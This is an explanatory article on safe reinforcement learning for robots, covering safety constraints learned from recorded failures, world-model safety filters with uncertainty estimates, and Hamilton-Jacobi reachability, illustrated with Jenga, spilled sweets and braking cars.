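# Safe reinforcement learning with constraints learned from failures and extended by uncertainty estimates

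## What problem do learned safety constraints solve?

Safe reinforcement learning studies agents, such as robot arms, drones or cars, that learn by trial and error and must avoid certain kinds of harm while doing so. A safety constraint marks some situations as off limits. Sometimes an engineer can write the constraint as a formula, such as a minimum distance to a wall. But nobody has a good formula for spilling a drink or for a stack of dishes about to fall, so those constraints have to be learned from recorded failures. Such records are short and never cover every way to fail, so some methods add a rule that keeps the agent out of situations where its predictions are unreliable.

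Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a method of this sort and tested it on a robot arm that plays Jenga. The arm has to pull one block out of the tower and place it on top without making the tower fall. The training data contained 720 recorded runs: 150 in which the arm moved at random and touched nothing, 480 successes and 90 failures. A Jenga tower can fall in many more ways than 90 recordings can show, which is the problem the method addresses.

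### Penalties and constraints

In reinforcement learning, the agent's world is at each moment in some state s (for a car, say, its position and speed). The agent chooses an action a, and the dynamics, a rule F, determine the next state: s₁ = F(s₀, a₀), and so on. Real dynamics can also involve chance. A reward r(s, a) scores each step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected return, which Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, define in the usual way as the expected value of

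r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

This sum does not treat a crash differently from other outcomes. The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for each crash, but this can still leave a policy that causes failures, as Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) show in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. In their simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch, push and tilt but not knock over. They penalised toppling and tried a range of weights for the parts of the reward. The trained policy still knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 runs because it had learned to lift the green block even when doing so would incur the penalty. They acknowledge that further tuning might have helped.

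Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right solution. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, gives a small example. The goal is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit, say 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. A penalty method would instead minimise cos x + c sin x, where c is the weight of the penalty. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. For any c above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, which respects the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight produces π/6. The example uses functions chosen to make the point, but the same thing can happen wherever the trade-off between goal and requirement has the wrong curvature, and in deep learning one rarely knows the curvature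 beforehand.

Penalising only the excess over the limit is better, but according to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of this kind typically match the constrained problem only as the penalty weight goes to infinity, and large weights can make the agent overly cautious.

Ramirez and colleagues' deeper objection to penalties is that they don't mean the same thing as constraints. Under a penalty, a policy can fail and still score well if it earns enough reward elsewhere, whereas a constraint sets a level that the agent either meets or misses. They acknowledge that constraints have drawbacks too. In particular, a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data, which matters a great deal for anything learned from data.

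A constraint that only limits an average can also be too loose. The standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, caps the expected total cost over many runs. A policy that crashes once in a hundred runs satisfies a cap of 0.01 crashes per run. That rate may be acceptable if the crashes only scratch paint, but not if they injure pedestrians. Li and colleagues object to average caps for this reason and require the constraint to hold at every step of every run. Enforcing this requires knowing which states to forbid.

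### Already failed, or bound to fail

Forbidding only the states in which a failure has already happened, called the failure set, is nearly useless. For a car heading towards a wall, the failure set contains every state in which the car touches the wall. By the time the car is about to enter one of these states, it may be too late to avoid the collision.

Suppose the car drives at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and has no room to steer. Its stopping distance is

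v² / (2b) = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m,

with v for the speed and b for the braking rate. At 8 m from the wall the car has touched nothing. Yet full braking from there only brings it down to √(100 − 2 × 5 × 8) ≈ 4.5 m/s by the time it reaches the wall. The state "8 m away at 10 m/s" belongs to the unsafe set: the states from which failure can no longer be avoided, whatever the agent does. The unsafe set contains the failure set and is usually a good deal larger. It also depends on more than distance. At 5 m/s the car stops within 2.5 m, so 8 m is plenty; at 15 m/s it needs 22.5 m. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, makes the same point about mobile robots, where orientation and the motion of other objects matter as well as speed.

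Control theorists often describe this in terms of where the system can stay safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a constraint set, the states in which the designer wants the system to stay. The failure set is everything outside it. A safe set is a part of the constraint set where some choice of actions can keep the system for the whole period of interest. For an unlimited period, the largest safe set is the constraint set minus the unsafe set.

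The block-lifting task has the same structure but no stopping-distance formula. Nakamura and colleagues took a sequence of actions they knew would end badly and ran two learned detectors on the camera images. The detector for the failure set responded only at step 28, the last step, when the red blocks had toppled completely. The detector for the unsafe set responded from step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip. This gives 14 steps of useful warning, but the earlier alarm is itself a learned estimate, and there is no stopping distance to check it against.

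### Failures without a formula

Distance to a wall is easy to compute, and so is the constraint in Wang and colleagues' example, where a car has to stay inside a race track and within set limits on its speed and turning rate. The constraint is harder to specify in another task of Nakamura and colleagues, in which a robot arm must pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The cameras cannot show where the sweets lie inside the bag. Even with that information, someone would have to write a function that identifies every state that counts as a spill, and model how the gripper, soft bag, sweets and table push on each other, which Nakamura and colleagues consider extremely difficult. But a person can see at once from a photograph of the table whether there are sweets on it.

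The researchers collected 1,300 runs (1,000 of random motion, 150 in which the arm grasped the bag cleanly, and 150 in which it spilled) and marked by hand the images that showed a failure. A classifier trained on these labels then detects failures in place of the missing formula. The simulated blocks needed less work because a simulator, unlike a camera on a real table, provides the angle of every block, so the researchers could count a block as fallen when it lay within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of the ground.

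Learning constraints from failures requires someone to produce the failures. Spilled sweets only need to be swept off the table. Rebuilding a fallen Jenga tower takes a few minutes, which is tolerable for 90 failures but tedious for 9,000. With a car, or a robot arm that works beside people, each failure is an accident. Careful operation leaves even less data about unsafe states, where it is most needed. In a simulated driving task, Seo and colleagues used expert runs that never entered the unsafe set. Little of the data therefore came from inside that set, and the model's predictions near its edge were too optimistic.

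### Prediction from pictures, and where it breaks down

To find the unsafe set, an agent needs to know where its actions lead. School physics is enough to predict this for a car and a wall. For a Jenga tower, the methods discussed here use a world model, a learned model that compresses what it has observed into a vector called the latent state and predicts the next latent state from an action. In the Jenga experiment, two cameras produce 393,216 numbers at every time step (256 × 256 pixels each, with three colour values per pixel), while the latent state has 1,536 numbers.

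Once the model can predict one step, it can predict the next from its own output, and so on. This sequence of states, predicted without new observations, is called an imagined rollout. It makes the approach practical because the model can simulate a clumsy pull by the arm thousands of times without anyone rebuilding a tower.

The end product is a safety filter, a rule that lets the task policy (the controller that pursues the goal) act when its action looks safe and otherwise switches to a fallback policy whose only goal is safety. The task policy can be any controller, including a person. When a human operator of the Skittles robot tried to yank the bag up by its closed end, Nakamura and colleagues' filter overrode the motion and the sweets stayed in. The filter did not interfere when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

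All of this depends on the world model being right. Data are in-distribution if they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't. For the Jenga arm, a practised pull on the usual target block is in-distribution. A tower with an entirely different block arrangement is OOD, because Seo and colleagues kept the arrangement fixed apart from small shifts. They report that the filter does not work reliably on other arrangements.

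A world model keeps making predictions outside its training data, and those predictions can look ordinary even when they are wrong. Seo and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but no training run showed it entering the rectangle. When the model predicted the outcome of a series of actions that led there, the predicted car jumped from the rectangle to a safe spot. A safety filter built on that model would learn that driving into the rectangle is safe. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses the same concern, that errors in the world model pass into the safety estimate built on it.

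Gaps in the data can also make a safety filter too pessimistic. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on a car that only went straight or turned left, and the resulting filter labeled states unsafe even when a right turn would have saved the car. Failures such as toppled towers come from optimistic errors, in which the filter treats an unsafe state as safe.

### Two sources of uncertainty

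It would help if the model could indicate where its predictions are worthless, which requires separating two kinds of uncertainty. If the arm repeats the same gentle pull on the same block twenty times, the tower may sway a little differently each time because the friction between the blocks varies in ways the cameras cannot detect. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system. More recordings would measure the scatter more precisely but would not reduce it. If the arm shoves a block sideways and no recording contains a sideways shove, the model's uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of data. Twenty recorded shoves would reduce it.

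The line between epistemic uncertainty and randomness depends partly on the equipment. A force sensor in the gripper might let the model learn to predict some of what looks random without it. But Seo and colleagues argue that the distinction matters in practice for a fixed set of sensors. A filter that reacts to every kind of uncertainty will tend to block ordinary contact with the tower, because contact is noisy even when harmless. Only epistemic uncertainty indicates that a situation is outside what the model learned from its training data.

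### From ignorance to danger

The approach makes two inferences. The first uses recorded failures to infer a boundary. In the Jenga data, the boundary learned from 90 failures and 630 other runs must also sort towers nobody recorded, first into fallen and standing, then into those the arm can still save and those it can't. The second infers danger from uncertainty. When the model can't reliably predict what an action will do, the agent treats the action as if it led to failure. UNISafe, the method of Seo and colleagues, adds this second inference to the earlier filter of Nakamura and colleagues.

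Seo and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty a "proxy" for hazards missing from the data. If the recordings show plenty of safe ways to do a task, many of the accidents will be among the things they don't show. A needless refusal also usually does less harm than a collapsed tower, so it is reasonable to treat uncertainty as a hazard. But it is only a proxy, because an action whose outcome is uncertain may still be safe.

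An unfamiliar state may be harmless. In one of Seo and colleagues' driving tasks, a car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of a square area. A car that swerved around the obstacle and left the square was safe, but the model had no data from outside the square, so its uncertainty there was high. The researchers tracked the car's true position and switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the square, which they could do only because they already knew that area was safe. An unfamiliar appearance does not always cause the same problem. When they changed the colour of the target block in the Jenga task, the uncertainty stayed below the alarm threshold and the filter kept working, but larger visual changes pushed the uncertainty above the threshold.

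A familiar state may also be dangerous. Seo and colleagues concede that predictions can be imprecise or biased even in-distribution, so low uncertainty does not guarantee a correct prediction. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes another way this can happen, using a ball that has to get past a block. The same push is safe in one scene and hazardous in another that differs only in the block's position. If the world model discards that position when it compresses the image, both scenes become the same latent state, and any filter that works from the latent state must either allow the push in both scenes or refuse it in both. A measure of unfamiliarity will not flag the hazard if that latent state is familiar from training.

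## How do observed failures become a constraint?

The methods of Nakamura and colleagues and Seo and colleagues both start with recorded runs. Each time step has an observation (camera images, usually with the arm's position), an action and a label of safe or failed. The label reflects only what has happened so far, so in a run that ends with a fallen tower, the frames before the fall are labeled safe, even those in which the tower could no longer be saved. The safety value function is used to find the frames where failure has become unavoidable. It gives the lowest margin the agent will meet from a state if it acts as safely as it can.

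The encoder, the part of the world model that compresses observations, turns each labelled image into a latent state z. A small neural network then maps z to a single number ℓ(z). Training adjusts the network so that this number comes out positive for safe images and negative for failed ones. Nakamura and colleagues minimise the loss

L = (1/N_safe) Σ max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + (1/N_fail) Σ max(0, δ + ℓ(z)),

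where the left sum runs over the N_safe safe images, the right sum runs over the N_fail failed ones, and δ is a positive constant. With δ = 0.75, a safe image that scores 1 costs nothing, a safe image that scores 0.5 costs 0.25, and a failed image that scores 0.5 costs 1.25. If δ were zero, the network could output 0 for every image and pay nothing.

After training, the failure set consists of all latent states z with ℓ(z) below zero, and ℓ serves as the margin function. The boundary of the set lies wherever the network's output crosses zero between safe and failure images, and is not specified by hand.

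Failure labels can come from a person, a simulator or a measurement. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) used measurable rules for two kitchen tasks. A frame of melting wax counted as a failure if a thermal camera showed an average above 72 °C, and a frame of a tilted bottle did if more than five grains of rice had visibly left it. Someone still had to choose these thresholds, such as five grains rather than one.

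A safety filter also applies the classifier to latent states predicted by the world model, which have no camera images. *How safe am I given what I see?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) lists missing safety labels on predicted states among the obstacles to forecasting safety from images. For the rice task, Kim and colleagues gave the world model three frames of a recorded run and had it predict the next 13. They then trained the classifier on such predictions, so that the inputs in training were of the same kind as those in use.

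### Scarce, late and wrong labels

Failed images are rare because few of the Skittles runs contained a spill, and only the later frames of those runs show it. The loss above compensates by averaging each class separately. Suppose a data set holds 9,500 safe and 500 failed images, and 50 of them (30 safe, 20 failed) look so alike that the encoder gives them nearly the same latent state. The classifier then has to give all 50 roughly the same score. That score would be positive with a single average over the whole data set, because the 30 safe images would outweigh the 20 failed ones. Separate averages make it negative, because the 20 failed images are 4% of their class while the 30 safe images are only 0.3% of theirs.

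In general, this loss puts the boundary where the share of failures among similar-looking images equals their share in the whole data set. Here that share is 5%, which makes the boundary cautious. If a team collects more failures until half its images show one, the threshold rises to 50%, and the boundary becomes less cautious even if the team didn't intend it.

Imbalance can also make the reported accuracy misleadingly high. When Kim and colleagues tested how well overheated wax can be detected from ordinary colour images, a simple classifier was right 87.0% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on failed images, was 62.6%. A classifier that labels every image safe scores 50% on that measure.

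Labelling a failure late may not change the unsafe set. Suppose the person who marks the Jenga frames notices each fall half a second late. The frames in between are wrongly labelled safe, but nothing the arm does in them can put the tower back up. The labelled failure still follows, so those frames still end up in the unsafe set. The edge of the failure set can move without changing the unsafe set as long as it only passes through states from which the agent could not have avoided failure.

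The learned constraint can be too loose when the agent is able to stop or turn back after a failure but before it is detected. Suppose the car with the 10 m stopping distance must not cross a painted line, and the crossing is visible from the camera's angle only once the car is 1 m over. The learned constraint lets the car start braking 9 m before the line, so it stops 1 m past it.

Scattered labelling mistakes mostly cancel because one score has to serve many similar images, but consistent mistakes move the boundary. This is a concern for Nakamura and colleagues' proposal to save effort by having vision-language models (models that answer questions about images in words) do the labelling. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested eleven such models on 250 failed and 250 safe images of a robot arm at work. The best overall, Gemini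 Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the failures. Qwen3-VL-8B labelled every image safe.

If 5% of images show a failure, then in every 1,000 images the best model would flag about 28 of the 50 failures and about 46 harmless scenes. If the failures it misses are all of one kind, such as a bottle nudged slightly out of place, the failure set will not include that kind. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that these models might serve as weak annotators but cannot yet define the failure set of a working filter.

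### Why a classifier is a poor measure of distance

A hand-written margin function usually measures a distance. For the same car heading for a wall, the natural margin is its distance from the wall. The safety value is then the distance left after full braking, which is 5 m if the car starts braking 15 m away, 1 m if it starts 11 m away, and negative if it starts less than 10 m away.

If the distance is replaced with a classifier that outputs +1 for "not touching" and −1 for "touching", the safety value is +1 at 15 m, still +1 at 10.1 m, and −1 at 9.9 m. The classifier puts the boundary in the right place, but its output does not show how close the boundary is.

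The loss produces this behaviour by design. For any group of look-alike images, it is linear in ℓ between −δ and δ, so training pushes a flexible network's output towards one of those two values. The "safe" and "failed" labels also don't show how close a safe image is to failure.

A filter that merely switches to the fallback policy at the last moment can live with this. A filter that adjusts the task policy's action has to compare many candidate actions, and a saturated safety value gives nearly all of them the same score. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, wanted a filter of this second sort. It picks the action closest to the task policy's proposal among those that keep a set fraction of the best safety value on offer. They therefore trained a margin function with a slope, from the same binary labels. Their loss is

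L = λ_w (mean ℓ over failed − mean ℓ over safe) + λ_gp · mean of (‖∇ℓ(ẑ)‖ − β)² + λ_sign L_sign,

where the λs are weights. The bracket pushes the scores of the two classes apart. The squared term, called a gradient penalty, restrains it. It takes a random point ẑ on the straight line between a safe and a failed latent state and penalises the network if the slope of ℓ there differs from a small target β. Adding a constant to ℓ changes neither of these terms, so L_sign, which is the earlier loss with δ = 0, is needed to put negative scores on the failed images and positive ones on the safe images.

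In a simulated task in which a car had to avoid two round obstacles, the largest jump in the margin between consecutive time steps averaged 1.2 with the plain classifier and 0.17 with the gradient penalty. The penalty also raised the F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, from 0.981 to 0.991, as false alarms fell from 2.5% to 0.60% of all states. The higher score hides a small increase in failed states classified as safe, from 0.63% to 1.0%.

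Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues also prove that a smooth margin leads to a smooth safety value. Write L_ℓ and L_V for the steepest slopes of the margin and of the safety value, and L_f for the largest factor by which one time step can stretch the distance between two nearby states. With discount factor γ, and provided γL_f < 1,

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}.

This condition is hard to meet. At γ = 0.995, the value in their training settings, L_f must stay below about 1.005, so the distance between two nearby states can grow by at most about half a percent per step. When a tower is about to tip, nearby states separate faster than that. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees these assumptions in a latent space and that contact between objects can make the bound weak. The theorem is therefore a reason to try a smoother margin, but the evidence for using one has to come from the experiments.

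The main hardware test used the bag of Skittles again. The task policy had learned from both safe and unsafe grasps, and each filter was tested from three starting positions, with 20 runs per position.

| Filter | Margin function | Spilled | Bag not lifted | Lifted without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to fallback policy | smooth | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Picks closest acceptable action | plain classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
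| Picks closest acceptable action | smooth | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Every filter prevented every spill, so the smooth margin did not affect safety here. It made the robot more useful, but only when combined with the filter that compares actions. The remaining stalls all came from one starting position, where the filter sometimes steered the arm into situations that were not in the task policy's training.

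The simulated car result is weaker than the reported 45% drop in the size of the filter's corrections suggests. That figure compares two filters that both use the smooth margin, and the switching filter made larger corrections with the smooth margin (2.0 on average) than with the plain classifier (1.5). For filters that compare actions, the smooth margin reduced the average correction from 1.3 to 1.1, with standard deviations of about 1.

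### Constraints from pictures, words and demonstrations

A classifier fixes the constraint at training time. If the owner of a table-clearing robot wants the left corner kept free today and the right corner tomorrow, the robot needs two classifiers. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply a picture of the forbidden outcome instead. The system encodes the picture and measures the cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1, between the encoding and the current latent state. A state counts as failed if the similarity exceeds a cut-off.

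Comparing raw latent states worked poorly, so the researchers trained an extra network, the projector, to bring out the features that matter for failure. In a simulated driving task, they trained it on pairs of images to reproduce a score that fell as the distance between the two car positions grew. They set the cut-off for similarity by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a threshold that a stated share of new data of the same kind will meet. The held-out data were pairs of images that count as the same failure, for example because the car positions lie within 0.5 m of each other. The cut-off is chosen so that, say, 90% of such pairs pass as similar.

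The cut-off therefore sets the size of the forbidden region, and it can be changed without retraining. When Agrawal and colleagues calibrated for radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, including a small margin they had added. Across 50 constraint pictures, the system's safety values sorted states into safe and unsafe with an F1 score of 0.971. A filter built for one fixed obstacle scored 0.980 on that obstacle. The gap looks wider in the errors that lead to crashes, since the adaptable filter passed 8.2% of unsafe states as safe and the fixed one passed 4.1%. Without the projector, 48% of unsafe states were passed as safe.

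On a real robot that swept sweets across a table, the filter kept the sweets outside the forbidden region in 98% of recorded states. Three fixed filters, each built for a different region, did much worse on arbitrary regions.

The convenience for the user depends on a lot of labelling beforehand. The sweeping task required 300 runs labelled with the objects' pixel positions, plus 4,000 labelled images for calibration. Because the projector learned from positions, a photograph can only constrain where objects may be. A photograph of sweets in a corner forbids sweets in that corner, and a photograph of a crushed sweet would forbid any sweet at that spot, whether crushed or not. Agrawal and colleagues also restrict the method to the kinds of pictures that the world model saw in training.

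Stating the constraint in words would be more convenient still. Tabbara and colleagues trained a filter that takes camera images and an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". It processes both with the encoder of π0.5, an existing model that controls robots from images and written instructions. In one simulated task, an arm had to move a block past a milk box, a wine bottle and a book. Without a filter, the arm hit a forbidden object in 76% of 50 scenes and always finished the task. With the language filter, it hit one in 46% and finished in 40%. In a table-wiping task, the filter reduced collisions from 84% to 72%, but the share of dirt wiped away also fell, from 62% to about 6%.

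Language is not the main cause of the weak results, since a version that received the exact positions of all objects and a code for the constraint also collided in 46% of scenes in the block-moving task. Language did steer the filter to some extent. When the arm headed for either a forbidden or a permitted object, it touched the forbidden one in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. With objects that were not in the training data, those figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

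The instructions could also express only a narrow range of constraints. Training needed a numerical failure function for every instruction, which the simulator computed from the distances between objects. Each instruction in effect selected one of these functions, and none existed for an instruction such as "don't spill the wine".

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning needs no failures at all. It starts from demonstrations in which nothing went wrong and assumes that the demonstrator pursued a known reward. If the demonstrator never takes an obviously rewarding shortcut, something probably forbids it. A common model gives a run τ with total reward R(τ) the probability

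P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z_C

if the candidate constraint C allows the run, and zero otherwise. Z_C is the sum of exp(R) over all allowed runs.

Suppose a robot arm playing Jenga can yank a block out diagonally (reward 5), pull it out slowly and straight (reward 3), or reach all the way around the tower (reward −5), and an expert chooses the slow pull all ten times. If nothing were forbidden, the slow pull would have a probability of about 0.12 each time, and the probability of ten in a row would be less than one in a billion. If the yank is forbidden, ten slow pulls are almost certain. The method therefore correctly infers that yanking is forbidden.

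The method learns almost nothing about the reach around the tower, because that route is slow and the expert would avoid it whether or not it is dangerous. Ten slow pulls have a probability of 0.997 if the reach is allowed and 1 if it is forbidden, so observing them raises the probability that it is forbidden from 50% to only 50.1%. Uncertainty-aware versions of the method keep these probabilities instead of committing to a single constraint, so the reach stays marked as unresolved. The method can express any constraint that changes what a competent demonstrator does, but it depends on having the reward right. If the expert avoids the yank out of habit, the method will still infer a constraint.

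### Many boundaries fit the same failures

The reach around the tower is one example of a problem that all these methods share. Suppose the recorded towers lean by 5° or less in the safe images and by 60° or more in the failed ones. A boundary at 10° classifies every image correctly, and so does a boundary at 55°. The classifier's loss is zero for both, so the boundary is not identifiable, meaning that the data don't determine where it lies. The gradient penalty doesn't solve this, because it sets how steeply the margin falls between 5° and 60°, and a margin with the right slope can still cross zero anywhere in between.

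The choice of boundary doesn't matter if a tower that leans by 10° will fall whatever the arm does, because both boundaries then lead to the same unsafe set. A late label can be harmless for the same reason. The choice does matter if the arm could still steady a tower at 10° or 20°, because the boundary then determines whether a lean of that size is forbidden.

The gap is worse when a whole kind of failure is missing. In the driving example of Seo and colleagues, no recorded run entered the purple rectangle, so a classifier that marks it as failed fits the data as well as one that marks it as safe. Agrawal and colleagues found a milder case with the sweeping robot. They had three fixed filters for three forbidden regions of the table, then chose a new forbidden region between two of those regions. None of the fixed filters gave a warning as objects moved through the new region. Each had learned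 its own region correctly, but no label covered the space between. The picture-based filter did respond, because its similarity score had been fitted to object positions all over the table.

Reducing the training errors can't settle such cases, because the errors are already zero. Settling them requires either labels from the gap or an assumption about it. The projector assumes that nearby positions are about equally bad. Seo and colleagues add another assumption by treating transitions as failures when the model cannot predict them.

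### Failures the cameras cannot see

More labels do not help if safe and failed situations produce the same image. Kim and colleagues built two tasks with this problem. In one, a robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax passes 72 °C, but a colour camera can't measure the wax's temperature. In the other, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty. A spill is visible to the camera once it happens, but full and empty bottles look alike beforehand.

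In the wax task, the task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so safety depended entirely on the filter. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with a colour and a thermal camera, but in only 3 of 20 with the colour camera alone. In the other 17, the fallback policy took over, often early, but it had not learned that lifting the pan would help.

In a simulated version, a vehicle starts in a hot zone and must leave before it overheats, but its colour image shows burn damage only after it has left. The fallback policy trained on colour images learned to avoid images of a burnt vehicle, so it stayed in the hot zone while the vehicle burned. This is an extreme case of the harmful kind of late label, because the agent can keep evidence of the failure from appearing while the failure still happens.

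Kim and colleagues propose a check that designers can run before deployment to estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an image removes. For the wax, colour images removed about 22% of this uncertainty and thermal images about 80%. These figures are lower bounds because they depend on how well a simple classifier predicts the label from the encoded images.

Extra sensors can help even if they are present only during training. The researchers trained another world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the thermal images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera. But training can't add information that the colour image lacks, and the filter still timed its interventions poorly. A wax brightness of 0.75 in the thermal image marked failure. The average brightness was 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21) when this filter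 intervened, and 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07) when the filter with a thermal camera did.

The remedy for the rice was a stricter threshold. In more than half of the cases where the next movements caused a spill, the colour-only world model had given a spill a probability below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made that mistake once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to choose the predicted risk at which the filter steps in for each model, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. This gave a threshold of 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the one with touch. With each filter, the robot spilled in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed the motion in 60% of trials and the colour-only filter in 18%.

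## How does a set of failures become a rule for action?

The margin function only shows whether the tower has already fallen, so the filter needs the safety value function to tell when a fall can no longer be avoided. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes safety values from the margins.

### The worst moment of the best run

Suppose an agent starts in state s₀ and its actions take it through s₁, s₂ and so on. The worst moment of the run is the smallest of the margins ℓ(s₀), ℓ(s₁), ℓ(s₂), … If that number is negative, the run contains a failure. The safety value of s₀ is the best worst moment that any choice of actions can achieve:

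V(s₀) = max over all action sequences of min{ℓ(s₀), ℓ(s₁), ℓ(s₂), …}.

Nobody can compute this by trying every sequence. With three possible actions and 100 steps there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ of them. But ℓ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it can come out of the maximisation. What remains after the first action is the same problem again, starting from s₁, and its solution is V(s₁) by definition. So

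V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(F(s, a))},

where F is the dynamics. This is the safety Bellman equation. The value of a state is its own margin or the value of the best state the agent can reach next, whichever is lower.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses an equation of the same form but adds the current reward to the value of the next state. Adding would be a mistake here because large margins at other steps can outweigh a failure. For example, one run might have margins of 2.5, 2.5, −1, 2.5 and 2.5, and another a margin of 1.5 at all five steps. The sums are 9 and 7.5, so an agent that maximised the sum would choose the run with the failure in it. The minima are −1 and 1.5, so an agent that maximised the minimum would choose the other run. Seo and colleagues write that taking the minimum over time makes the value "remember" safety-critical events, since no later margin can make up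 for an earlier failure.

A small example shows the equation at work. An agent can be in one of four states:

| State | Margin | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tower fallen) | −1 | nothing; it stays in 0 |
| 1 (tower tipping) | 0.5 | nothing; it slides into 0 |
| 2 (tower leaning) | 1.5 | stay, or step down to 1 |
| 3 (tower upright) | 2.5 | stay, or step down to 2 |

State 0 has V(0) = −1. State 1 is not a failure, but its only successor is state 0, so V(1) = min{0.5, −1} = −1. The agent can stay in states 2 and 3, so V(2) = 1.5 and V(3) = 2.5. The failure set is {0} and the unsafe set is {0, 1}.

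For small systems, a computer can solve the equation by dividing the state space into a grid and updating the value in every cell until the values stop changing. The racing car of Wang and colleagues has five state variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable would have 10 billion cells. In one of the tasks of Nakamura and colleagues, the latent state has 544 numbers, so even two grid points per number would give more than 10¹⁶³ cells, which is too many to compute. Reinforcement learning avoids the grid by updating the value only at states the agent visits and using a neural network to estimate it elsewhere.

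### Why learning needs a discount

Reinforcement learning starts with a guess for V and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the equation. This can fail even with four states. In state 2 the agent can stay put, so for any guess between −1 and 1.5 the equation becomes V(2) = min{1.5, V(2)}, which every number in that range satisfies. If the initial guess is V(2) = −0.5, the updates never change it, and the learner permanently treats a safe state as unsafe.

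Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed this problem with a discount factor γ:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(F(s, a))}.

State 2 now has a single solution, 1.5. With γ = 0.9, the bad guess of −0.5 becomes −0.3, then −0.12, then 0.04, and each update removes a tenth of the remaining error. In general, if two guesses differ by at most some amount, one update leaves them differing by at most γ times that amount, so all guesses converge on the same answer. Such an update is called a contraction. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason temporal-difference learning, the standard method of learning a value from successive states, converges to a unique safety value. The argument assumes that the learner can set each state's value separately.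 A neural network can't quite do that, because a change at one state also shifts the values of others.

The discount also changes the answer. In the example,

V(1) = 0.5(1 − γ) − γ = 0.5 − 1.5γ,

which is negative only if γ exceeds 1/3. With γ = 0.3, the value is 0.05, and the tipping tower counts as safe.

The discount factor γ must be higher if the fall takes longer. Suppose a doomed tower passes through k tipping states, each with a margin of 0.5, before it lands. The value at the start of the fall is 0.5 − 1.5γᵏ, which is negative only if γᵏ exceeds 1/3.

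| γ | V(1) | Longest slide still marked unsafe | Updates needed to shrink an error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | none | 4 |
| 0.9 | −0.85 | 10 steps | 44 |
| 0.99 | −0.985 | 109 steps | 459 |

Nakamura and colleagues' robot runs at 15 steps per second, so 10 steps take two thirds of a second and 109 steps take about seven seconds. A discount near 1 gives longer foresight but slower learning.

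Discounting can make a doomed state look safe, but not the reverse. The discounted equation averages the minimum with the state's own margin, which is never below the minimum, so discounting can raise a state's value but not lower it. Practitioners therefore usually raise γ towards 1 during training.

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discount in this construction "ad hoc". *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, instead applies the discount inside the minimum. In the simplest version of that idea, the margin at step t is multiplied by γᵗ. Then V(1) = −γ, which is negative for every γ, so the tipping tower is never misjudged. But the value of state 2 falls to zero, because the agent can wait there forever while γᵗ × 1.5 shrinks.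 All safe states end up with a value of zero, which is right at the boundary, so a small error by a neural network would flip the sign.

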